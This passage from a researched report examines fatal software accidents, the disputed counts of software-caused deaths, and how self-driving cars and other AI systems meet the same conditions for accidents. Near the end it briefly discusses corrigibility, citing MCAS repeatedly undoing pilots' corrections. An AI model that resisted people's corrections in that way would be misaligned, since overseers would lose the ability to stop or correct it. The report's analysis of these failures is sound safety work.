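| Wrong output looks valid, or silence looks normal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the computer; the pilots saw warnings, but none about MCAS |
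| People have to catch the error without enough time or information | Yes | No: nobody could step in | Yes | Yes |
| People or valuable property are in the path | One patient at a time | A rocket and four satellites | About 50 million people | Everyone on board |

Only two conditions held in all four cases. First, people or property were exposed to the failure, which is unsurprising because otherwise there would have been no accident to study. Second, and more informative, the wrong output or lack of output looked normal to the people or machines that relied on it. The blackout also shows that software can do great harm without moving an actuator.

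The Therac-20's independent circuits and the third pilot on Lion Air's flight from Denpasar suggest that removing one of the conditions that make a software fault deadly can be enough to prevent deaths.

Conditions drawn from four accidents will fit those four, so they need testing on another case. Qantas Flight 72 is a good test because its fault resembled the 737 MAX's, but everyone survived.

### Qantas Flight 72

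On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. It was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight computers pushed the nose down twice, less than three minutes apart. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces both events to false readings from a data unit and a gap in the flight-control software.

The A330 had three data units, each reporting its own angle of attack. The software normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared all three to detect errors. If unit 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle reading, the software kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the reading stayed wrong for more than a second, the software rejected that unit. The first dive happened as follows:

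1. Unit 1 briefly reported an angle of about 50 degrees, when the true angle was about 2. The software ignored the reading and kept the last good value.
2. The false reading ended within a second, so the software did not reject the unit.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, the software accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with unit 3. At that moment unit 1 was sending another false reading.
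4. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26 degrees, which would mean that the aircraft was about to stall. The software moved the elevators to push the nose down.

Unit 1 had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, but investigators could not establish why. This type of unit is known to have done so only three times in 128 million hours of operation. One was on the same aircraft in 2006, when the crew received false stall warnings for half an hour but the flight path did not change.

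The first dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 119 people (110 passengers and nine crew members), 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

Flight 72 met most of the five conditions. The flight computers received false readings marked as valid, and the pilots' controls had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds. When the first flight computer gave up control of the elevators, another running the same software took over and caused the second dive.

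The main difference from the 737 MAX was how far the software could move the control surfaces. Two functions could push the A330's nose down in response to a high angle of attack. At that moment, one could move the elevators by about 4 degrees and the other by 6, and the 10 degrees they reached together was close to the most they could command. The tailplane itself did not move, whereas MCAS moved the whole tailplane and could do so repeatedly until it reached its limit.

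The A330 also had a check that worked, though late. Each flight computer calculated the elevator position twice, in separate channels. The channels read the data at slightly different times, so the false readings made their results differ, and the computer stopped controlling the elevators about two seconds after the dive began. After the second dive, the system switched to a simpler mode without the 4-degree function. According to the ATSB, the aircraft was therefore unlikely to make many more dives as steep as the first.

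The aircraft lost 690 feet in the first dive, less than 2 percent of its altitude, partly because the crew reacted promptly. High altitude gave them room to recover, but it does not fully explain why the outcome differed from that of Lion Air Flight 610. That flight was at about 5,000 feet for much of the time its crew fought MCAS, and a single loss of 690 feet would have left it above 4,300 feet.

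Airbus had also restricted both functions near the ground. The 6-degree function worked only above 65 percent of the speed of sound, with the flaps and landing gear retracted. Below 500 feet, the other function acted only if the high reading lasted at least two seconds, and the software would have rejected a faulty unit before then. In Airbus's simulations of a dive just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

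The ATSB classed the accident as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and thought it very unlikely that the gap in the software could have caused a much worse accident. So even when no independent check stops a wrong command in time, the result may still be survivable if the software has little authority and cannot keep repeating the command.

### Wrong answers and silence

One flight can't show how often each condition occurs. Lorraine Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, provides some numbers. Prokop is NASA's senior specialist in software, and her teams collected 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused a loss or a close call. They put the same questions to each incident and found that:

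- The software gave erroneous output in 85 percent of the incidents and failed silently in 15 percent.
- Additional code could have prevented 40 percent of them. Often the missing code would have handled a situation that nobody had anticipated.
- In 16 percent, the project could not reasonably have foreseen the problem.
- A reboot would have solved the problem in only 4 of the 55 incidents, or 7 percent. Three of those were silent failures.

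These figures help explain why wrong output that looks valid is so common in accidents. A simple timer can detect that a program has stopped, but a person or another system needs some idea of the right answer to detect a wrong one.

Prokop describes many of the ratings as subjective, and some for famous cases are debatable. She rates the Ariane 5 failure as one that more code could not have prevented, although a limit like the one on the vertical bias probably would have. She rates the blackout as fixable by a reboot, but FirstEnergy's staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and the alarm program stayed frozen. A more thorough restart might have worked. She also counts both Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX crashes as unforeseeable. This is reasonable for Qantas 72 but hard to accept for the 737 MAX, because one of Boeing's own test pilots had judged a slow response to MCAS catastrophic.

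The choice of incidents also affects these percentages. Nine in ten are from aerospace, and more than half involved spacecraft. An incident had to cause a loss or a close call to be included, so a program that froze and was restarted without harm would not count. Silent failures therefore probably make up more than 15 percent of all software failures, and reboots probably work more than 7 percent of the time.

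The study partly supports Leveson's claim that software accidents seldom come from coding errors. Only about one incident in six (the paper gives both 16 and 18 percent) involved a traditional programming mistake, such as a race condition. None came from a compiler, an operating system or the choice of programming language. But many of the others involved wrong configuration data or operators' commands rather than flawed requirements. The four famous accidents look unusual by this measure, because Prokop classes three of them, the Therac-25, Ariane 5 and the blackout, as programming mistakes.

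### Programs that fail together

Ariane 5's backup computer and FirstEnergy's backup server failed because they ran the same software as the machines they were meant to replace. One possible remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are unrelated, both should fail on the same run only once in a million runs.

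In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently of each other. 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

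Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Some joint failures would happen by chance. If p₁ is the first program's failure rate, p₂ the second's, and so on, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

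P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

If the programs failed independently, the failure rates that Knight and Leveson measured would lead two or more programs to fail on the same test about 126 times in a million tests. The actual number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One method is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one student allowed for only one of these cases. This was an error in geometry, not in the specification.

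The programs were short, the longest about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson warned that several versions used together might be less reliable than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests, but they did not conclude that the method was useless. They also cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs.

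Separately written versions might not have helped Ariane 5, since every team would have received a specification that left out the new rocket's flight path. They would have had a better chance in Ohio, where the race condition came from a coding error, not the specification, and another team would probably not have made the same error. Prokop recommends that a separately written backup also have its own requirements and tests.

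Cost has been another obstacle to N-version programming. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with it again because language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions. But those versions could still share mistakes.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The systems that worried him most are complex, so their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another too quickly for people to have much chance to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they are more parts that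 can interact. Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

The blackout fits his description well. After the Sammis–Star line failed, the blackout spread across the north-east in seven minutes, helped by relays meant to protect individual lines. The 737 MAX crashes also fit. In each, one bad sensor made the control column shake, distorted the speed and altitude readings and activated MCAS, and the crew had to find the common cause within minutes.

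Protective functions, such as Ariane 5's shutdown rule and the A330's stall protection, caused much of the harm in these cases. The National Research Council mentions a similar problem with airliners' collision-warning system, which has contributed to at least one near miss. It also warns that automation tends to make failures rarer but more severe. According to Leveson, many, and perhaps most, of the errors in working software are in error-handling routines.

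But Perrow's theory explains the Therac-25 poorly. A circuit that checked the turntable's position would have prevented the Tyler overdoses and the second one at Yakima. The overdoses took seconds, but AECL had weeks or months between them to act.

Leveson's own explanation is that accidents happen when a system lacks a constraint, a limit on its behaviour that engineers could have designed in. It is easy to state the missing constraint in each of the four cases:

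- The Therac-25's beam must not come on at X-ray strength unless the target is in place.
- Ariane 5's guidance units must keep sending their best estimate of the rocket's angle.
- Grid operators must be told when their alarm program stops.
- MCAS must not move the tailplane so far that pilots cannot hold the nose up.

After the accidents, AECL, ESA and Boeing added constraints of this kind and kept their machines in use. Leveson also recommends making dangerous actions hard and safe ones easy, unlike in the Therac-25, which operators could restart with a single key.

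Her best evidence that careful design can prevent accidents in complex systems comes from SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme that the US Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Before that, the Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average, but by 2017 it had lost none that the programme had certified. Submarines improved in other ways over those 54 years, and Perrow could reply that inevitable accidents may still be rare. But the record makes it hard to argue that safety measures achieve little in such systems.

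The main objection to Leveson's view is that missing constraints are much easier to see after an accident. Airbus had reviewed, analysed and simulated the A330's flight controls without finding the 1.2-second gap. But Airbus did not need to know about the gap to limit how far its software could move the elevators, and on Flight 72 those limits kept the unknown fault from destroying the aircraft. Perrow is probably right that some faults will always get through, but engineers can often limit in advance the damage those faults can do.

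Such limits have drawbacks. In Ohio, equipment that automatically cut off some customers might have contained the blackout, but FirstEnergy would have had to accept occasional smaller power cuts. Sometimes no safe limit exists. A rocket must be able to swing its nozzles a long way to stay on course, and it cannot stop in mid-air. At Kourou, the last protection was the empty land around the launch pad.

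## How many people have software failures killed, and are the four cases typical?

Nobody knows how many people software failures have killed, because nobody has the job of counting them. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, writes that no government agency investigates software failures or even records the accidents in which they kill someone. He contrasts this with cars. The US road safety agency records every fatal crash, about 40,000 a year when he wrote, and researchers use the records to find out which design features save lives.

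Researchers have therefore made their own lists from newsletters, newspapers and accident reports. The totals range from fewer than 20 deaths to about 15,000, depending on the list and on what counts as a death caused by software.

### Counts from newsletters and newspapers

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie published an early attempt at a count, "Computer-related accidental death", in 1994. He sorted fatal accidents by cause into physical faults, software errors and problems in the interaction between people and computers. According to a Korean outline of the paper by the blogger yabrielus (2018), MacKenzie thought his data was insufficient and wanted someone to collect it systematically. He concluded that design faults alone seldom cause these deaths.

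In *Software-Related Fatal Failures*, Sycofyllos and Enoiu (2021) collected 73 fatal accidents from 1978 to 2014 in which software was a crucial contributing factor. They used similar categories of cause, plus one for accidents too poorly documented to classify, and graded the evidence for each case as good, poor or controversial. They warn that the list is not exhaustive and that its death tolls are estimates.

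Most of their cases come from a long-running series of reports on computer risks that Peter Neumann edited. His index to those reports, *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (2015), omits many recent cases because, he notes, it has become so laborious to maintain. A fall in recorded cases in later years might therefore mean only that the editors had less time.

The largest count comes from newspapers. Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014), in *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*, searched three news archives for English-language articles from 1980 to 2012 that contained the word "glitch". A search for "bug" returned mostly articles about insects or illness. A program grouped the 386,381 articles into 58,577 stories, and the researchers read a sample of 6,705 stories. Of these, 3,977 were about software, and 47 of those reported a total of at least 1,691 deaths.

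Ko and colleagues estimated that the roughly 35,000 software stories in the whole collection contain about 15,000 deaths, based on the 1,691 deaths in the 3,977 stories they read. But their sample was not random. It included every story covered by at least six articles, plus a random selection of the rest, and journalists write more about accidents that kill people. If the unread stories reported deaths at a tenth of the rate, they would add only about 1,300 deaths, for a total of about 3,000.

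The method also makes the count too low by leaving out news in other languages, accidents that journalists described with another word, and accidents that newspapers didn't report. Ko and colleagues relied on reporters for the causes, and they acknowledge that reporters tend to speculate. Their examples of reported deaths include a Los Angeles Times figure of 102 for sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, which covered both a software-related brake flaw and other problems.

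*FAIL* (2024) describes a prototype that uses language models to collect and group such news stories, which would save most of the 1,000 hours. The prototype would still depend on what journalists chose to report.

Derek Jones, who writes the Shape of Code blog, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2005 he searched British accident statistics and found no deaths attributed to software. He also read 44 US aviation accident reports from the previous five and a half years that mentioned software, and found none that attributed the accident to it. Years later, in *The 520'th post*, he wrote that in the previous decade nobody had attributed an accident with 100 or more deaths to software faults. The investigations of the 737 MAX crashes have since changed that. Jones allowed that software deaths might be hidden "in ones and twos" within other causes, or that investigators might have been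 unable to reproduce the fault and so could not prove it.

### NASA's seven fatal cases

Prokop's list of 55 incidents, mostly in aerospace, is smaller but easier to check because her teams accepted only incidents with credible documentation. Seven of the 55 incidents killed people.

| Accident | Deaths | What went wrong with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | 4 | Gave massive overdoses after fast typing |
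| Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991 | 28 | Lost track of an incoming missile |
| Radiotherapy in Panama, 2003 in Prokop's list | 15 | Set lethal doses after staff entered data in an unexpected way |
| Red Wings Flight 9268, 2012 | 5 | Did not allow for an unusual landing |
| Airbus A400M, 2015 | 4 | Lacked some of its parameters |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 | Pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor |
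| BD Alaris infusion pump, 2020 | 1 | Delivered drugs incorrectly |

The Panama accident resembled the Therac-25's in its effects. Software from Multidata Systems calculated each cancer patient's radiation dose. Staff traced the outlines of the blocks that shielded healthy tissue, and if they traced them counterclockwise, the program accepted the drawing and could set a lethal dose that looked valid. Jackson points out that the FDA had certified the equipment, 15 years after the Therac-25.

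In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery should have intercepted it. The battery's computer kept time using a number rounded to 24 bits, and the rounding error grew the longer the system ran. *Software Horror Stories*, a web list of accidents from Tel Aviv University, gives the error as 0.36 seconds after about 100 hours. A missile travelling at six times the speed of sound covers roughly 700 metres in that time, so the software could not track the Scud.

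The specification called for 14 continuous hours of operation against aircraft. After 14 hours the error would have been about 0.05 seconds, or 100 metres for the same missile and much less for an aircraft. As with Ariane 5, people used the software in conditions its specification did not cover. Restarting the system would have reset the clock, and Prokop rates this as the only case of erroneous output in her list that a reboot would have fixed. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

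An A400M military transport aircraft crashed on a test flight in 2015, killing four people. Prokop attributes the crash to parameters missing from the installed software, which she classes as an error in the data, not the code. A program that passes all its tests can still be dangerous if someone installs it without the parameters it needs.

The seven tolls add up to 403, an average of about 58 deaths per entry. The 737 MAX accounts for 86 percent of the deaths, and the other six entries are all well below the average. The median is 5. Without the 737 MAX, the average would fall to 9.5 and the median only to 4.5.

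When a few accidents are much larger than the rest, the average reflects the largest one so far more than a typical one, and it will jump again when a larger one occurs. A forecast of 58 deaths would have been too high for six of the seven accidents and far too low for the seventh. The newspaper stories have the same pattern, with a median of 8 deaths and an average of about 38 among the 44 that gave a number.

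Prokop counts the two 737 MAX crashes as one case because they had the same cause. Counting them separately would raise the median death toll from 5 to 10 and lower the average to about 50.

### Which deaths belong to the software?

The death toll depends heavily on what counts as a software failure. A list compiled by eWeek, a technology news outlet, has eight accidents and 428 deaths, and 384 of those deaths came from two airliner crashes that are not on Prokop's list.

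In 1997 a Korean Air 747 crashed on the approach to Guam. eWeek gives 225 deaths, and the National Research Council gives 200. A system on the ground was supposed to warn when an aircraft was too low. The Council writes that the crash "would almost certainly have been avoided" if that system had been configured correctly. The software did not cause the aircraft to fly too low, and the aircraft would presumably have crashed anyway without a warning system.

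In 1995 an American Airlines jet descending towards Cali, Colombia, hit a mountain, and 159 people died. eWeek cites a University of Bielefeld report, which found that the flight-management software gave the pilots insufficient and conflicting information. Baseline magazine's copy of the same list credits the report to Colombia's aviation authority. A jury held the software's maker 17 percent responsible. Attributing only that share of the deaths to software would give 27 instead of 159.

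Without Guam and Cali, eWeek's total drops from 428 to 44. The 28 Patriot deaths raise the same question as Guam, because an Iraqi missile killed the soldiers and the software only failed to stop it. Leaving them out too reduces the total to 16. The total for the same eight accidents can therefore differ by a factor of more than 25 depending on which deaths are counted, even when everyone agrees on what happened.

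A rule that counts only harmful commands is too strict, because it would exclude the alarm program in the 2003 blackout, which controlled no equipment but probably contributed to many deaths. A rule that takes in almost any accident where a computer was present is too broad. Tel Aviv University's list, for example, includes the US warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after misleading output from its tracking software. The most useful test is whether the accident would have been avoided if the software had worked as its users reasonably expected. Guam and the Patriot pass that test, but they should be counted separately from the Therac-25 because their software failed to remove a danger that already existed.

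Death counts can differ even when everyone agrees that software was involved. For the Panama radiation overdoses, eWeek gives five deaths and Prokop gives 15. The patients had cancer, and radiation injuries can take a long time to kill, so a later count would probably be higher. The sources also disagree about blame. eWeek attributes the overdoses to "faulty use of software", whereas Jackson blames "poorly engineered software". Both descriptions fit, because the program produced lethal doses when a user drew a shape in a particular direction. The Therac-25 is the best-documented medical case, but its counts differ too. The National Research Council gives more than five deaths, eWeek three and Prokop four.

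These disputes hardly affect the median. If Prokop's list had 3 deaths for the Therac-25 and 5 for Panama, the median would still be 5. Adding Guam and Cali to the list would triple the median to 15.

### What the lists leave out

The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety, notes that most computer failures injure nobody and that the public hears of them only when they are of general interest. Accidents can be listed only if they become known, so those that kill many people at once are more likely to appear in a list than those that kill one.

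Suppose, for example, that software causes 100 accidents that kill one person each and 10 that kill ten each, and that a list includes five of each kind. The true average is 200 deaths over 110 accidents, or about 1.8 per accident, while the average in the list is 55 over 10, or 5.5. The list makes the average accident look about three times as deadly as it is, even though every entry is correct.

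Prokop's own list has a clear sign of this. All three of its medical incidents were fatal, while none of its 31 spacecraft incidents killed anyone. Medical software failures are not always fatal, but Prokop added the incidents from outside aerospace because they were well known, and a harmless failure of a hospital device does not become well known.

Medicine is probably where most of the uncounted deaths are. According to the National Research Council, an FDA database records almost 30,000 deaths from medical device failures between 1985 and 2005. Jackson writes that it is unclear how many of them involved software. An FDA study found that software caused 7.7 percent of device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Software's share of deaths could be much higher or lower than its share of recalls, because a recall counts a product once, however many people the product hurt. Multiplying the two figures,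 which gives about 2,300 deaths, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the total.

The database is also incomplete. An older US government study examined more than 1,000 device failures and found that the FDA had heard about only 1 percent of them. Jackson estimates that perhaps one failure in 40 reaches the agency.

The uncertainty is even greater for hospital deaths in general. Gresham College (2018) cites a high estimate that preventable harm contributes to 440,000 deaths a year in US hospitals. Nobody has measured how many of those deaths involve software, but if one in a thousand did, that would be 440 a year, more than the seven accidents in Prokop's list killed in total.

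Near misses are even harder to count. In October 2005 an Airbus A319 flying from Heathrow to Budapest lost power in the cockpit, including to the radio, so the pilot could not send a distress call. Investigators noted that the pilots could have restored the power, but the display did not show the necessary step because other items came before it in a list. The incident is on record because aviation authorities investigate such events even when nobody is hurt. A hospital in Chicago lost access to all its medication records for almost a day, and staff rebuilt them from the nurses' paper notes. No patient was injured, and the case is known mainly because two researchers wrote about it.

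### How the four cases compare

Ariane 5 is the most typical of the four cases in that nobody died. There were also no deaths in 48 of Prokop's 55 incidents, or in almost 99 percent of the software stories that Ko and colleagues read. The most common consequence in those stories was delay, usually of hours or days. But few failures destroy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment, as Ariane 5's did. Among the stories that stated a sum, the median loss was $7.7 million.

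The Therac-25, with about three deaths, is close to the median for fatal accidents. The 737 MAX is extreme. Its two crashes together killed more people than the 270 reported in the deadliest story in the newspaper sample. The blackout is the hardest to place, because eWeek counts 3 deaths, Prokop counts none, and the study of New York alone suggests about 90. If other infrastructure failures caused similar numbers of uncounted deaths, the lists understate the harm from the kind of accident that affects the most people.

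The four cases are more typical in how the harm came about. MacKenzie's conclusion that design faults rarely kill by themselves fits the Therac-25, the blackout and the 737 MAX, where people received misleading information or none. By Prokop's classification, none of the four had a fault like the A400M's, in which the code worked but the data was bad. She expects data errors to matter more in future because developers now adapt one program to many uses by changing its configuration.

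### Deaths per hour of use

To work out how dangerous control software is, one would have to divide the deaths it has caused by the total hours it has run, and nobody has that total. The National Academies called the lack of systematic reporting a serious problem because it makes the risks hard to estimate.

Operating hours are known for some individual systems. The type of data unit on Qantas Flight 72 mislabelled its data about once in 43 million hours, never fatally, and the Ohio alarm program ran for more than three million hours before its race condition appeared. The National Research Council reported in 2007 that software had played a part in only a handful of aviation incidents, and that many people credited the certification process. Jackson is less sure that certification is the reason, because studies had not yet shown that one of its most expensive testing requirements was worth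 the cost.

The 737 MAX was certified under the same system, and two of the aircraft crashed within about two years of the first deliveries. The good record of avionics in general did not protect passengers from a new function with a new fault. Averages hide differences between programs and between the tolls of individual accidents.

A long safe record for one program is better evidence, but it proves less than people tend to assume. A program that fails at random in a fraction p of its uses has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n uses without failing. For p = 1/1,000, this chance falls to 1 percent after about 4,600 uses. Jackson accordingly says that testers need about 5,000 tests without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a program fails less than once in a thousand uses.

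The Tyler clinic treated 500 patients safely before its first Therac-25 overdose. By the same formula, that record could rule out, with 99 percent confidence, only a risk greater than about one overdose per 110 patients.

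## Do AI systems meet the same conditions?

Self-driving cars are the best case to examine, because in them AI already controls a heavy machine among people. Such a car has the same control loop as a thermostat. Its sensors are cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and its actuators are the steering, brakes and motor. Its software differs from a thermostat's because nobody can write rules for recognising every cyclist in every light. Engineers instead train a neural network, a program they adjust automatically until its answers match a very large set of examples.

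Most of the recent evidence comes from two companies. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and Tesla sells cars with Full Self-Driving, a feature that steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. The most fully explained death, in Tempe in 2018, involved neither company.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a main road, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h), with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs.

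| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Predicted movement, or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
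| 1.5 | Unknown object | The car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. But whenever the program changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. Successive positions of five, four and three metres from the lane would show that a person is walking toward it, but from the latest position alone the program could not calculate her direction. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

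Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her during that second. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if braking within a set limit could avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently.

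The police estimated that the car could brake harder than that limit allowed. At the braking rate they estimated, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and it was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

Limits on the software's authority saved the aircraft on Qantas Flight 72, but in Tempe a limit on braking contributed to a death, because braking was the safe action. Engineers therefore have to know which action is dangerous before they restrict the software, and in traffic the dangerous action changes from moment to moment.

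### Checks that do not depend on the AI

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system on. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Still, the NTSB concluded that switching off the system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. AECL had made the same mistake when it left the Therac-20's interlocks out of the Therac-25.

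Uber and Volvo said they did not run Volvo's braking alongside Uber's system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Using AI did not require this decision, and after the crash Uber made Volvo's braking available alongside its own system.

But an independent check is harder to build for AI than it was for the Therac-25. A circuit can measure whether a beam is too strong, while a check on a car's driving has to recognise a person in the road, which is the same difficult problem the driving software faces. The check will also have false alarms of its own.

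In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, then began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, just as shutting down a broken guidance computer is usually right on a rocket. Nothing outside the driving software checked whether someone was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company recalled 950 cars.

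Learned software also gives reviewers less to check. After the Ariane 5 explosion, investigators could point to one line of code with no limit on the horizontal bias. A neural network has no line that defines a pedestrian, because what counts as one depends on the training examples. A situation missing from those examples is like a missing requirement, except that nobody can find the gap by reading the code. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from the Therac-25, the 737 MAX and other disasters, points out that checking a system against its specification works only if someone has anticipated the situations it will meet. Ariane 5 already had this problem, and AI makes it worse.

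### The same software in every car

The cars in a robotaxi fleet share their faults, as Ariane 5's two guidance computers did. In November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Recalls of this kind usually mean a software update rather than a workshop visit. The recalled vehicles ran two generations of Waymo's driving system.

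In a recall over closed freeway lanes, Waymo reported 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three of the cars entered closed construction zones in the same Californian city on separate occasions. Unlike one driver's failure to notice a closure sign, a gap in shared software can cause the same mistake wherever a car meets the same situation.

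The cars do not all fail together, however, because each is on a different street, whereas Ariane 5's two computers received almost the same input within a fraction of a second. A fleet would need a common trigger, such as a bad update, to fail in the same way.

AI could also weaken backups that people write separately. If one language model wrote all the versions instead, they might share mistakes, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

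### Wrong answers that look right

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. "Vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" were all valid classifications, and the only sign that they were doubtful was how often they changed.

Waymo's other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. As with MCAS, the software's response suited the information it had, but that information was incomplete.

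The same can happen with software that doesn't control a machine. Kroll and colleagues describe a program that chose which patients should receive extra care. Its developers used the past cost of a patient's treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same illness, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias, but the scores did not look wrong.

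Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018) that AI makes such errors harder to learn from, because engineers may not be able to reconstruct why a neural network produced an answer and may not recognise a near miss. He warns that "we may not get many warning shots".

His warning has been too pessimistic for self-driving cars. The NTSB could use logs to follow the Uber software's classifications to a tenth of a second, while Leveson and Turner had to rely on AECL's description of its code. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times without hurting anyone, and the regulator acted on those incidents. His warning may fit better where errors are less visible than a car in a closed lane, such as when a patient wrongly receives no extra care.

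Still, this is the condition that AI most clearly makes more likely. All four older accidents met it, and a neural network almost always produces an output, even in situations its training examples didn't cover.

### People who are supposed to step in

Uber relied on its operator to prevent emergencies. The NTSB found that she had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before. She had completed the same loop 73 times, and nothing in her record suggests that she was unusually careless. The company had rewarded her for her work a few months earlier.

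The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about this complacency. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car to one. It also reports Uber's claim that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

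Tesla's customers have less training than Uber's operators. *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha, describes dozens of videos found by NBC News in which drivers appear to sleep while their Teslas drive. Some owners use a folded banknote to cover the camera that monitors them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has several investigations of Tesla open:

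- In October 2025 it began to examine 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six reports, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a car drove into an intersection against a red light and hit another vehicle.
- In March 2026 it moved an investigation of 3.2 million cars to the last stage before a possible recall. Soha reports that this one includes nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal.
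- In June 2026 it opened an investigation after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* reports that the driver told police he had been using driver assistance.
- In October 2026 it was reviewing a petition that claims Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000, speed in school zones, as Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports.

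NHTSA found the red-light and visibility reports serious enough to investigate, but an open investigation does not establish that the software was at fault, and a driver who has just crashed has a reason to blame it. Without the number of miles driven, the counts also cannot show whether the feature is more dangerous than an unaided driver.

Some writers on AI safety have drawn a different lesson from the 737 MAX. They call MCAS a failure of corrigibility. A system is corrigible if people can correct or stop it. The comparison is useful because MCAS kept undoing the pilots' corrections, but the cutout switches did turn it off.

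The Tempe crash shows the limits of corrigibility as a protection. The operator could have turned off Uber's system at any time by touching the brake, the steering wheel or the accelerator, but was not watching the road.

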